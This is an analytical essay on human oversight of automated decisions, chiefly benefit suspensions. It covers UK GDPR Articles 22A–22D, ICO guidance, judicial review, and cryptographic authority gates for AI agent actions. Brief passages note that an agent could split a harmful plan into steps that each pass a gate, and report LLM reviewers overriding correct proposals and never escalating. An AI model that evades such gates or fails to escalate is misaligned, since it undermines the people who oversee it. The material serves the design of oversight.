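### Britain's lighter rule

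Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| 22A | A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. |
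| 22B | An institution may not make a significant, solely automated decision using sensitive data, such as health data, unless the person explicitly consents or strict conditions on necessity and public interest apply. It also may not rely on certain pre-approved public-interest purposes. |
| 22C | For every significant, solely automated decision based on personal data, including those that 22B permits, the institution must inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. |
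| 22D | Ministers may make regulations that say what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, if Parliament approves them. |

The main change is that most solely automated decisions are now lawful. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), which assesses the likely effects of its new guidance, describes this as a move from prohibition towards safeguards. During the bill's passage, a critical submission to UK Parliament had argued that the human in the loop, though "not a panacea", was working as a safety net. It pointed out that the DWP cites human involvement as a key safeguard when it uses automation to detect benefit fraud.

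A British institution therefore gains less from a nominal reviewer than a European one does. If the reviewer's involvement turns out not to count, the institution may usually continue, provided it offers the four safeguards. The exception is decisions that use sensitive data. An agency that suspends disability benefits will almost certainly use health data, so the reviewer's involvement may be what makes the suspensions lawful.

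The Act's test for the intelligence services helps clarify what "meaningful" means. Under that test, a decision is automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The reviewer who spends 40 seconds on each case has that opportunity 600 times a month. Parliament chose a different test for everyone else, which suggests that for a benefits agency the opportunity to disagree isn't enough.

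### What the ICO counts as meaningful

The Act doesn't define meaningful involvement any further, so institutions look to the regulator. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
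- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO says that the list is not exhaustive and that reviewers should apply it to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases have no human involvement. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the institution should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, so the senior manager who sets the agency's threshold is not meaningfully involved in anyone's suspension.

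The 40-second reviewer meets some of these requirements. She sees each case before the agency stops the money, and her 12 overrides show that she can change the outcome. She probably fails on the last point, because nobody can take in a claimant's file in 40 seconds unless it is very short, and she may also fail on training. If the agency's only records are 588 approvals without reasons, it will struggle to show that she met either requirement.

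The ICO gives no minimum time for human review, and its examples don't cover borderline cases. In one, a system works out a person's benefit entitlement without human involvement, which is solely automated. In another, an HR manager reviews data from an automatic clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness, which counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO doesn't say how closely the manager looked. Checking clock-in times might well take 40 seconds, and that might be long enough, but checking whether someone is still entitled to a benefit would usually take longer.

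Many institutions seem to be making what the law treats as solely automated decisions without knowing it. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its key finding that many employers using such tools are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, many of them had called their tools decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved.

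Thirty employers is a small sample, but the finding makes the official statistics hard to trust. Only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of the large ones, reported making solely automated decisions in 2024. The ICO noted in its assessment that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and inferred that the true figure is low because people remain involved. Its own interviews with employers suggest another explanation, that organisations assume the label is accurate.

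The ICO's tests are not final. The ICO published them on 31 March 2026, and its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) marks them as a draft for consultation, which closed on 29 May. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) gave summer 2026 as the expected date for the final version, but the ICO's own schedule gave winter 2026. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on the subject as "forthcoming".

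A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow, though Arnold & Porter don't expect it to take effect before 2027. The code will carry more weight because the ICO takes such codes into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO spent October and November collecting evidence for the code on AI agents, which act on people's behalf and may leave even less for a reviewer to do.

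### The duty to inquire

If the agency's reviewer passes the ICO's tests, claimants lose the four safeguards in Article 22C. These include the right to *human intervention*, a fresh look by a person after the decision, which claimants lose because there was *human involvement* before it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* warns institutions not to confuse the two. Claimants may still have rights under other laws, as LOTI notes, but those laws mostly predate the model and may not require anybody to check whether it works.

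*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that English public law already requires it. The argument rests on a dispute about grammar schools that reached the House of Lords in the 1970s. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools and had to select pupils for them quickly. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary concluded that the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to adopt the previous council's comprehensive scheme.

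Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not informed himself adequately, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them.

An official who suspends a benefit because a model recommends it may be in much the same position. She knows the alarming fact that the model has flagged this claimant, but she hasn't found out how reliable the flag is. Huq argues that where a model materially influences a decision, the public authority must look beyond the facts of the individual case and inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. Its reliability depends on its design, the quality of its training data and how well it has been tested. The more the authority relies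 on the system, the more it must find out, and an agency that follows 98% of the recommendations relies on it almost completely.

However, courts have not made this duty very demanding. In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide what inquiries to make. A claimant can't win by showing only that further inquiries would have been sensible. The court will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough (the *Wednesbury* standard). The missing information must also be so central that deciding without it was irrational. In a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. That should help claimants where the law says an agency "may" suspend a payment and leaves the rest to its judgment.

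Paul Craig, who writes a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts this is enough. Huq reports that Craig thinks the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests that courts should review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is flexible enough. If an authority relies heavily on a model, information about the model's reliability becomes central to a rational decision, and a court can insist on it without changing the test.

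A judge applying *Wednesbury* and one applying Craig's stricter review would probably agree about an agency that asked nothing. They might disagree about an agency that asked the provider and got only the two flattering error rates from the original example, both of them true. The first judge could well find that a reasonable authority might have stopped there. The second would be more likely to ask why the agency never worked out, with simple arithmetic, that 47% of the recommendations were wrong. Craig's review is better here because an agency most needs to ask a second question when the first answer reassures it.

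Huq's post is a legal argument, not a ruling. The duty binds only public authorities, so it would not have helped OQ against a private lender or the drivers against Uber.

### Where the tests disagree

The 40-second reviewer does badly on every test except the one for the intelligence services, so two other reviewers better illustrate how the tests differ. The first spends 20 minutes on each case and also approves 98% of recommendations, but her model is nearly always right and the agency has tested it thoroughly. The second also spends 20 minutes on each case but works with the original model, approves 83% and doesn't know how often it is wrong, because the agency never checked. Each verdict below is only the likely one, and those under SCHUFA assume that the ruling extends to an agency running its own model.

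| Reviewer | SCHUFA: is the model's output the decision? | ICO's draft: is a person meaningfully involved? | *Tameside*: did the agency inquire enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds, 98% approved, poor model, never tested | Yes | No | No |
| 20 minutes, 98% approved, excellent model, tested | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| 20 minutes, 83% approved, poor model, never tested | Unclear | Probably, if she has enough training | Probably not |

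The Court of Justice relied on how often a low score led to refusal. That evidence doesn't distinguish a reviewer who checks everything and agrees from one who checks nothing. A careful reviewer agrees more often with a better model, which makes the model's recommendation more likely to be treated as the decision. This is strange and seems unfair to the reviewer, but it makes some sense for the claimant. If the outcome nearly always follows the score, a claimant who wants to know why the agency stopped paying needs to know how the score works.

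The other careful reviewer exposes a gap in the ICO's approach. She reads the files, uses her judgment and overrides 100 recommendations, so her involvement is probably meaningful and the claimants lose their safeguards under Article 22C, even though 39% of the suspensions she approves are wrong. The ICO does expect reviewers to understand a system's limitations, and if those include its error rate, she doesn't meet that expectation. The final guidance could make clear that the error rate is included. Otherwise these claimants have to rely on *Tameside*, which means going to court and proving what the agency didn't ask.

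The legal consequences differ too. If the 40-second reviewer's suspensions count as solely automated and no exception applies, all 588 are unlawful in the EU, including the 320 that were correct. In Britain, unless the agency used sensitive data, it could make the same suspensions lawfully by offering the four safeguards. A claimant who won under *Tameside* would normally get the suspension quashed, but the agency could then make proper inquiries and suspend the payment again.

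## Authority gates: what must be shown before a recommendation takes effect

Courts and regulators usually examine a decision after it has taken effect, and by then a claimant may have gone months without money. An authority gate sets requirements that must be met before the decision takes effect. At the hypothetical benefits agency, a claimant's payments would continue until someone had shown that each condition for suspending them held in her case. The agency has to decide what those conditions are, who may confirm that they hold, and how far a reviewer may overrule the model. A reviewer with too much power can ruin good recommendations as well as correct bad ones.

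### Evidence that the model cannot supply itself

Software that controls AI agents usually monitors which tools an agent uses, how often and with what inputs. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, points out that this monitoring can't show whether the facts behind an action are true. An agent's prescription may name a real drug and a plausible dose even though nobody has checked whether the drug interacts with the patient's other medicines. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes copying how institutions control doctors and financial officers. In the United States, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a clearance for drug interactions and a valid federal registration, each of which comes from a separate source, and nobody has to follow the doctor's reasoning.

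Under this design, an agent can plan as it likes but can't carry out certain high-risk actions itself. It has to collect evidence and take it to a *hub*, the software that acts as the gate. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's two examples, an agent wants to release a new version of a program:

1. The agent declares its *intent*, the particular action it wants to take. The hub replies with a random identifier for this request and a list of the attestations it requires.
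2. The agent contacts the sources on the list, here a testing system, a code-review system and a security scanner. Each source checks one condition and returns an attestation containing its finding, the identifier and an expiry time. The source signs all of this with a private key, so the agent can carry the attestation but can't forge or edit it.
3. The hub checks each *signature* against the public keys it already holds for its sources. It then checks *binding* (whether the identifier matches this request, so that the agent can't reuse old evidence), *freshness* (whether any attestation has expired) and *completeness* (whether every required attestation is there). A single failure ends the request.
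4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the attested facts and to nothing else. In the example, the tests must have passed and must cover at least 80% of the code, two people must have approved the change with no comments left unresolved, and the scanner must have found no serious flaws. The hub denies anything that the rule doesn't expressly permit.
5. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a permit that works only for that action.
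6. The hub adds its decision and the evidence to a log in which each entry contains a code calculated from earlier entries. Anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain. An outsider can check the signatures, apply the rule again and see whether the hub decided correctly.

The same facts always produce the same answer, so an official can't quietly relax the rule. The gate can also require proof that an earlier action was authorised before it allows the next. In Salfeld-Nebgen's other example, a hospital's hub doesn't authorise a drug for a transferred patient until it has a signed receipt showing that the release of the patient's earlier records also went through the gate. A benefits agency could likewise require a receipt for a person's suspension before demanding repayment from them.

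Salfeld-Nebgen has published working code but no trial, so we don't yet know how many bad actions the design would stop or how much delay it would add. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that collecting several attestations may be too burdensome for routine actions, but 600 suspensions a month are few enough and serious enough to justify it.

The log may also carry legal weight. *Mandato* (2026), a similar scheme, relies on EU rules that give records with *qualified* electronic timestamps and seals a legal presumption of integrity. If an agency used these timestamps and seals, its log would be presumed free of tampering unless someone showed otherwise. The presumption doesn't cover whether the facts in the log were true.

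### Keeping the duties apart

Signed attestations prove little if the person who wants the action also controls the sources. Organisations have long relied on *separation of duties*, under which, for example, the employee who requests a payment can't also approve it. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) applies this to AI agents by giving separate parts of a system the power to plan, to enforce the rules, to carry out actions and to keep the record. Only the part that carries out actions holds the credentials to do so, which makes the record complete. At the benefits agency, only the payment system should be able to stop a payment, and only when the gate authorises it. If a supervisor can also stop one from an ordinary staff screen, the log will omit those cases but still look complete.

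The record also has to cover what happens after authorisation. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a system authorised an action from evidence that the action took place. For instance, an official may authorise the agency to restart a payment, but the claimant may still receive nothing because her bank details are out of date. The payment system should therefore send back its own receipt.

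The same paper proposes a way to prove that a case satisfies a rule without disclosing the private facts. A tax authority could confirm that a claimant's income is over the limit without revealing the amount. That would protect her privacy, but it would give the official deciding the claim less information. Without seeing the figure, the official couldn't notice that it includes a one-off redundancy payment.

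Changes to the gate need a separate authority too. The National Audit Office found that when HMRC's staff moved the payroll check, HMRC did not have to tell the Home Office or the board that had approved the data sharing. *Mandato* describes a better arrangement in Dedalo, a document-sorting system in Italian local government. Dedalo can learn new rules from data, but they take effect only after a formal administrative act. A benefits agency could require such an act before anyone drops a condition from its gate.

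### A certificate for each action

Salfeld-Nebgen's gate suits an organisation that can send every high-risk action through one hub. Many organisations use systems from several suppliers, and some of these systems let an outside check stop an action, while others only report the action afterwards. Wang (2026) designed the action certificates in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* for such organisations. Each certificate records who authorised the action, on what evidence and with what result, and the system fills it in over five checkpoints.

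| Wang's checkpoint | What happens | Nearest part of Salfeld-Nebgen's gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-action admissibility | The system allows the action, warns about it, blocks it, simulates it first or holds it for approval | The fixed rule |
| Action open | The system creates the record to which everything else attaches | The declared intent and its identifier |
| Assumption capture | The system records what the agent believed or relied on | The signed attestations |
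| Approval | The action waits if policy requires a person to review it | No separate step, but the rule can require a person's approval |
| Outcome closure | The system records the result and the evidence | The receipt and the log |

The two schemes differ most in how they treat assumptions. Wang's certificate records the agent's assumptions, whether or not they were true, while Salfeld-Nebgen's hub accepts only what an independent source has signed. Signed evidence is clearly better for deciding whether to suspend a benefit, since the agency's model is so often wrong. Wang's record would be more useful afterwards, for working out why the model was wrong.

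Wang also classifies approvals by whether they could have stopped the action. With a *pre-execution gate*, the action can't start until a person approves it. With *observe-only* approval, the evidence arrives after the action. Two other classes cover actions that another system controlled and actions that ran with no firm gate. If an official approves a suspension after the payment has stopped, the approval is no better than observe-only, however carefully the official read the file.

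The certificate names the person who requested the action, the policy owner, the system owner, the final authority and anyone who approved the action. To fill in those names, the hypothetical agency would have to decide who is responsible for the model's mistakes. Blocked actions also get certificates, so the agency would have a record of the suspensions it considered but didn't make.

Wang tested the scheme on 24 sample actions, such as sending data outside a company, and replayed each in four kinds of system to make 96 cases. The software chose the intended response every time, compared with 58% for a set of static rules and 38% for a single risk score. But Wang designed both the scheme and the test and kept the cases private, so the perfect score mostly shows that the software sorts actions as its designer would. Accuracy fell to 88% without information about where an action's effects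 would go, and to 92% without the classes of approval, which is more informative than the perfect score. The four kinds of system also supplied only 52% of the records that Wang expected, because some reported too little or too late. An agency with a similar mixture of systems would have certificates with large gaps.

### A gate for suspending a benefit

The US Privacy Act already contains a gate of this kind for agencies that match sets of records by computer. An agency may not suspend, reduce or end someone's federal benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, notified the person of its findings and of the chance to contest them, and waited for the reply period to end. That period is 30 days unless another rule sets a different time. To verify the information, the agency must investigate the individual case. If a match suggests that a claimant has savings,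 the agency must confirm the amount, whether she could actually use the money and when she had it.

The Act lets an agency act sooner if waiting would threaten public health or safety, and a board of the agency's senior officials can waive verification for some simple and highly reliable data. But the Act also forbids an agency to supply records if it has reason to believe that the recipient is skipping these steps. Under a similar British law, the Home Office would have had to stop sending travel records once it had reason to believe that HMRC was suspending payments before making enquiries.

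The American rule applies to matches between records, so it might not cover a suspension based only on a model's score, but its conditions are still a good starting point. Suppose the invented agency's benefit depends on income, and the model recommends suspending a woman's payments because she seems to earn too much. The gate requires four attestations before the payment system can act.

| Condition | Who attests to it | What the gate checks |
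|---|---|---|
| Recent income record | The tax authority | The record concerns this woman and this request, is no more than seven days old and shows an income over the limit |
| Notice sent | The agency's mailing service | The notice went out on a stated date, with the findings and an explanation of how to contest them |
| Reply period over | The office that receives replies | Thirty days have passed and no reply is waiting unread |
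| Approval | A named official with the power to refuse | The official approved after seeing the other three attestations |

The model recommends the suspension on 1 March, the tax authority sends the income record on 2 March, and the agency posts the notice on 3 March. When the 30 days end on 2 April, the income record is a month old and has expired, so the agency must request another. If the woman lost her job in mid-March, the new record should show it, and her payments will continue. The official approves last, so that the new record and any reply to the notice are available.

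The condition about unread replies goes further than the American statute, which requires only that the time to reply has passed. Without this condition, an agency with a backlog could suspend someone whose proof had arrived but had not been read.

HMRC's experience gives some idea of how much an income check could help. Its late payroll check cleared 5,327 of the 14,156 people whom the National Audit Office counted as eligible or cleared, or 38%. If checking the income record cleared the same proportion of the 280 entitled people whom the agency's model flags, it would prevent about 105 wrong suspensions before an official opened a file, compared with the 84 that reviewers prevented in the original example. However, HMRC's check was lenient and may also have cleared some people who had moved abroad.

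The reply period costs money because the agency keeps paying people who aren't entitled, but HMRC's figures suggest the cost is small. According to Marks, the first rollout had identified about 9,300 ineligible claimants by July 2026 and protected around £60 million. A month's Child Benefit for two children is about £195 at 2026–27 rates. If all 9,300 claimants had two children, another month's payments would have cost £1.8 million, or 3% of the amount protected, and HMRC could have tried to recover it.

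HMRC has since built something close to this gate. When it restarted the exercise in March 2026, it moved the payroll check to the start and gave claimants a month to reply before suspending payments. It also excluded claimants whose child was born after the absence. At first it opened only 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked how each one was handled.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The final share may be higher, because eligible people's cases tended to close sooner in the first rollout, and only 8% of the cases closed by the end of that November were ineligible. HMRC is still writing to many people who are entitled to the money, but they can now keep it while they prove this, if they reply in time.

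### What a gate cannot catch

A *false record* can pass every check. HMRC's travel data included people who had booked a flight but never boarded it. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands without Child Benefit* describes a mother whom the data recorded as having flown, although she never checked in and was in hospital with sepsis at the time. If the Home Office had signed that record for a gate, the signature would have been genuine and the record complete and up to date. The Home Office had advised HMRC that the data alone could not establish residency. The best protection is a second source that gets its information about the claimant in a different way, such as an employer's payroll, because a second signature on a copy of the same record adds nothing. Payroll records, however, miss self-employed people.

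A gate enforces a rule whether or not the rule is good. Some people in Northern Ireland flew abroad and returned by land through the Republic of Ireland. Their records correctly showed a flight out and no flight back, but HMRC wrongly took this as a sign that they had emigrated. Marks reports that of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland whom HMRC investigated, 744 (90%) were eligible. Better evidence about the flights would not have helped them. HMRC needed to test the rule on different groups of claimants before applying it, and the National Audit Office has recommended that HMRC analyse how the risks vary between groups.

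Facts can also *change after the check*. Expiry times limit the gap between checking a fact and acting on it. For facts that can change abruptly, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests very short expiry times or another check just before the action. But a benefit suspension continues after it takes effect, so facts can also change while it is in force. If the woman in the example loses her job in May, her April suspension still has a valid income record behind it. The agency could put an expiry date on the suspension itself, so that payments restart unless a new record supports stopping them.

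Someone may meet every condition of a gate and still act for the wrong purpose. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal HMRC report, which said that suspending payments first would protect public funds and also have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". The policy thus used the loss of a family's income to get the family to make contact. Income records would not reveal that motive, but an agency has less reason to act on it if it must send a notice and wait for a reply. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges the same weakness for AI agents, which could break a harmful plan into steps that each pass the gate.

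The gate also applies only to the actions the agency has put behind it. If suspensions need four attestations and "payment delayed pending enquiries" needs none, staff under pressure will probably delay a lot of payments instead.

Finally, a fixed rule can't anticipate every case. If the woman is in hospital and never opens her letter, all four conditions may still be met, because the mailing service can attest only that the notice went out, not that anyone read it. Howarth (2026), in *Judgment Preservation in Augmented Intelligence Systems*, proposes checking again at the point of action whether the case is one the institution authorised the system to handle. An unusual case, an irreversible effect or a challenge from the person affected could trigger this check. Software could do part of the checking, but Howarth warns against letting it become a "box-ticking ritual". An official who notices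 that the woman answered every earlier letter within days might ring her before approving anything.

### How far a reviewer may overrule

The official's approval is the part of the benefits gate that requires judgment, and the agency has to decide how much power that approval carries. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested how much difference a reviewer's power makes. The reviewers were two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and no people took part.

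Each of the 96 policy tasks offered seven options and set out what seven imaginary people wanted. An option was acceptable only if it came close enough to the wishes of one protected person. The best option was the acceptable one that came closest, overall, to what all seven wanted. A proposal could therefore be in one of three states:

- *correct*, meaning the best option
- *violating*, meaning that it failed the protected person
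- *suboptimal*, meaning acceptable but not the best.

Ali planted one proposal of each kind in every task, so each model had 288 proposals to review. For each one, the model filled in a form stating whether the proposal broke the binding rule, any option it recommended instead, and the relevant figures for both. Ali then applied two rules to the same completed forms, so any difference in the results came from how much power each rule gave the reviewer. Under *broad override*, the reviewer's recommendation became the final decision whenever the software could read the form. Under the *evidence gate*, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the form proved that the proposal broke the binding rule and that the replacement obeyed it. Software checked the form's figures against the task.

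With broad override, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with something worse. The evidence gate prevented all of these errors by design, since a correct proposal breaks no rule, so the informative result is how many errors broad override made. The gate repaired violating proposals to the best option just as often as broad override did. Its drawback was that the reviewer could no longer improve suboptimal proposals, because they broke no rule. The loss was small in this task, since broad override had turned only two of the 96 suboptimal proposals into the best option with Qwen as reviewer, and six with Mistral.

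The gate blocked far more improvements in a second task, in which the models reviewed choices among seven portfolios of public projects. The best portfolio was the one with the greatest total benefit among those that stayed within a budget and reached enough of a protected group. With broad override, Qwen made 57 of 96 correct proposals worse, and Mistral made 39 worse. But Qwen also replaced 49 of the 96 suboptimal proposals with the best portfolio, and Mistral replaced 84. The gate blocked all of these improvements.

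### When the gate is worth its cost

Whether an institution gains from the evidence gate depends on how often each kind of proposal turns up. Ali's formula for the expected effect, in slightly simpler notation, is:

Δ = c × dC + v × dV + u × dU

Here c, v and u are the shares of proposals that are correct, violating and suboptimal. Each d is the gate's success rate for that kind of proposal minus the rate under broad override, in percentage points. If Δ is positive, the gate leads to the best option more often than broad override does.

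To find the break-even point, consider only acceptable proposals, so that v is zero and u is 1 − c. The two rules do equally well when:

c × dC + (1 − c) × dU = 0

c = −dU ÷ (dC − dU)

For Qwen in the policy task, the gate saved 85 of 96 correct proposals, so dC is 88.5. It also blocked two of 96 improvements, so dU is −2.1. The break-even share is therefore 2.1 ÷ 90.6, or 2.3%, and the gate does better if more than that share of the acceptable proposals are already correct.

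| Task | Reviewer | dC | dU | Break-even share of correct proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen | 88.5 | −2.1 | 2.1 ÷ 90.6 = 2.3% |
| Policy | Mistral | 88.5 | −6.3 | 6.3 ÷ 94.8 = 6.6% |
| Portfolio | Qwen | 59.4 | −51.0 | 51.0 ÷ 110.4 = 46.2% |
| Portfolio | Mistral | 40.6 | −87.5 | 87.5 ÷ 128.1 = 68.3% |

Ali also had each model write its own proposals for the policy tasks and then review them in a separate session. Of Qwen's 82 acceptable proposals, eight (9.8%) were correct. That is above its break-even share, and the gate outperformed broad override by 6.3 points. Qwen with broad override did worse than no reviewer because it corrected two proposals but spoiled seven of the eight that were already correct.

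Of Mistral's 93 acceptable proposals, four (4.3%) were correct. That is below its break-even share, and the gate did worse by 2.1 points, though a difference this small could be due to chance. The formula therefore predicted the right direction both times. This was an easy test, because the estimates came from the same tasks and models.

These figures measure only how often each rule reached the best option. An institution may care more about never breaking the binding rule. The gate did better on that measure in both tasks, by as much as 28.5 points for Qwen's portfolios when the three kinds of proposal were equally common. A hospital with a maximum safe dose could reasonably choose the gate even if that meant missing many small improvements.

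### Retain, replace or escalate

The original form always asked for a recommendation, which may have encouraged the models to make changes. Ali therefore repeated 48 of the policy tasks with a new form that let the reviewer retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate it when unable to verify the comparison. The two models behaved in opposite ways.

| Proposals (48 of each) | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
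| Correct | Retained all 48 | Replaced all 48 with something worse |
| Suboptimal | Retained all 48 | Replaced 46, reaching the best option in 30 cases and breaking the binding rule in five |
| Violating | Made 27 acceptable and retained 19 | Made 47 acceptable |

Qwen stopped making correct proposals wrong, but it left many violations in place. Given the choice, Mistral replaced nearly every proposal. Neither model escalated any cases, even though Mistral was wrong about every correct proposal. An institution therefore can't assume that a model will pass a case to a person when it should.

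The new form also changed how useful the evidence gate was. For Mistral, the gate now saved all 48 correct proposals and blocked 30 of 48 improvements, which raised the break-even share from 6.6% with the original form to 62.5 ÷ 162.5, or 38.5%. An institution that redesigns its reviewer's screen after measuring the reviewer therefore has to measure again. Asking for more evidence didn't reliably help either. When Ali required one more figure on the original form, Qwen found the best option less often, while Mistral found it more often but returned 38 forms out of 288 that the software couldn't read.

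Ali's experiment used two small models from 2025, compressed to run on a single Apple computer, and the stronger models available in late 2026 might spoil far fewer correct proposals. The tasks had seven options and a known right answer, whereas decisions about people often have no known right answer. The gate also depends on how well the binding rule is written. Ali warns that with an incomplete rule, the gate can "preserve the wrong objective very reliably". The experiment can't show how well human reviewers judge recommendations.

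### Who should have to produce the evidence

Ali's gate and the benefits gate put the burden of proof on opposite sides. In Ali's experiment, the proposal stands unless the reviewer proves that it breaks a rule, whereas under the benefits gate, the payment continues unless the agency proves its case for stopping it. If the agency used Ali's gate, a suspension would go ahead even when the official had serious doubts but could not prove that it broke a rule. The model would then be what Lee and colleagues call a manager, and the arrangement would fit badly with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the freedom to disregard the model's output.

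Ali's formula also supports letting officials refuse freely. In the original example, reviewers overturned 5% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones. If the agency took away their power to refuse, it would gain 5 percentage points of accuracy on the right recommendations and lose 30 on the wrong ones. It would therefore do better without refusals only if more than 86% (30 ÷ 35) of the model's recommendations were right, and only 53% are. This assumes a wrongful suspension is as bad as an undeserved payment. If it is twice as bad, the threshold rises to 92%.

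Demanding evidence makes more sense when an official wants to be harsher than the model, for example by ending a claim when the model recommended only a suspension, or by suspending someone it never flagged. Such a case should go through the gate from the beginning, with its own income record, notice and reply period. For ordinary cases, the agency should ask for the same short reason whether the official approves or refuses, so that neither is easier.

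## Which cases go to a person

The benefits agency's gate requires an official to approve every suspension, but nobody looks at the 9,400 cases each month that its model doesn't flag. *Deferral* means sending a case to a person instead of letting the model's output settle it. Institutions choose which cases to defer in five main ways, which they can combine.

| Basis for choosing | Example at the benefits agency | Main weakness |
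|---|---|---|
| The model's uncertainty | Officials see every case in which the model is less than 90% confident | The model can be confident and wrong |
| Stakes and reversibility | Officials see every case in which a mistake could cost someone their home | Somebody has to estimate the harm in advance |
| Category | Officials see every case that involves children, loss of income or liberty | Easy cases in the category use up officials' time |
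| Direction | The model may continue a payment but never stop one | Nobody notices payments that should have stopped |
| Random sample | Officials see 200 cases a month, picked by lot | Most mistakes fall outside the sample |

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose the model has a probability *m* of being wrong about a case, and the result after review has a probability *r* of being wrong. Review costs *c* and a mistake costs *L*. Following the model then costs m × L on average, and review costs c + r × L, so review is cheaper when:

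m × L > c + r × L

m − r > c ÷ L

The agency should therefore subtract the reviewer's chance of error from the model's, multiply the difference by the cost of an error, and send the case to a person if the result exceeds the cost of review. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) traces rules of this kind to Chow's work on the trade-off between errors and declining to answer.

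The agency's model is wrong in 280 of its 600 recommendations (46.7%). After review, 196 people wrongly lose their payments and 16 wrongly keep them, a total of 212 mistakes (35.3%). Review therefore lowers the error rate by 11.3 percentage points. If a review costs €20 and either kind of mistake costs €1,000, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake (c ÷ L) is 2%. This is well below 11.3%, so review saves more than it costs, and would do so even at €113 a case.

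Reviewing the 9,400 unflagged cases fails the same test. Only 80 of them (0.85%) are wrong, so even a perfect reviewer could not reduce the error rate by 2 points. The agency would spend €188,000 on review to prevent at most €80,000 of harm.

However, the rule compares only following the recommendation with reviewing it. The agency could also ignore the recommendation and keep paying. That would be the worst choice for the 600 flagged cases if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, but not if a wrongful suspension were twice as bad as an undeserved payment.

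| What the agency does with the 600 recommendations | Both mistakes cost €1,000 | A wrongful suspension costs €2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspends everyone | €280,000 | €560,000 |
| Reviews them all and suspends 500 people | €224,000 | €420,000 |
| Suspends nobody | €320,000 | €320,000 |

If a wrongful suspension does more than about one and a half times as much harm as an undeserved payment, an agency with these reviewers would do better to suspend nobody. For a family that can't pay its rent, the harm is probably greater than that. The agency would then need better reviewers, or the independent evidence its gate requires, before the model was worth using.

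### Too few reviewers

At 20 minutes a case, the 600 reviews take 200 hours a month. If each official has 100 hours for them, the agency needs two officials. With only one, 300 cases go unreviewed in the first month. If unreviewed cases are held until the official can get to them, the backlog reaches 1,800 after six months, and a new case waits six months for review. If the official spends ten minutes on each case instead, the reviews will probably get worse. If the agency suspends the other 300 people without review, mistakes rise from 212 to about 246.

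*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the queue in the cost of review. In its model, the cost of sending a case to an expert is the cost of the review itself plus the expected increase in later costs from a longer queue. The system defers only when the expected cost of the model's error is higher than this total, so it defers less as the backlog grows. The researchers tested the method with language models on mathematical and medical questions. On the medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts kept up with the work, but a large difference when they fell behind.

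The agency's single official clears 15 cases a day, so a case that joins a queue of 300 waits 20 working days. If each day of waiting costs €5, the review costs €120 instead of €20, and c ÷ L rises to 12%. That is more than the 11.3 points that review gains, so reviewing an average case costs more than it saves. Skipping reviews for this reason would be a dangerous policy, because an agency could cut its staff and then use the resulting queue as a justification. Flagging fewer people is a better response to a long queue than skipping reviews.

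A short-staffed agency also has to decide which cases to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a test with 720 answers, half of them wrong, and a budget of 144 reviews, so even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. The paper compared ranking by risk of error alone with ranking by risk, ease of repair and severity together. Both rankings found nearly as many wrong answers as the budget allowed, but the combined ranking selected about 102 errors that the available evidence could correct, compared with 43 for risk alone.

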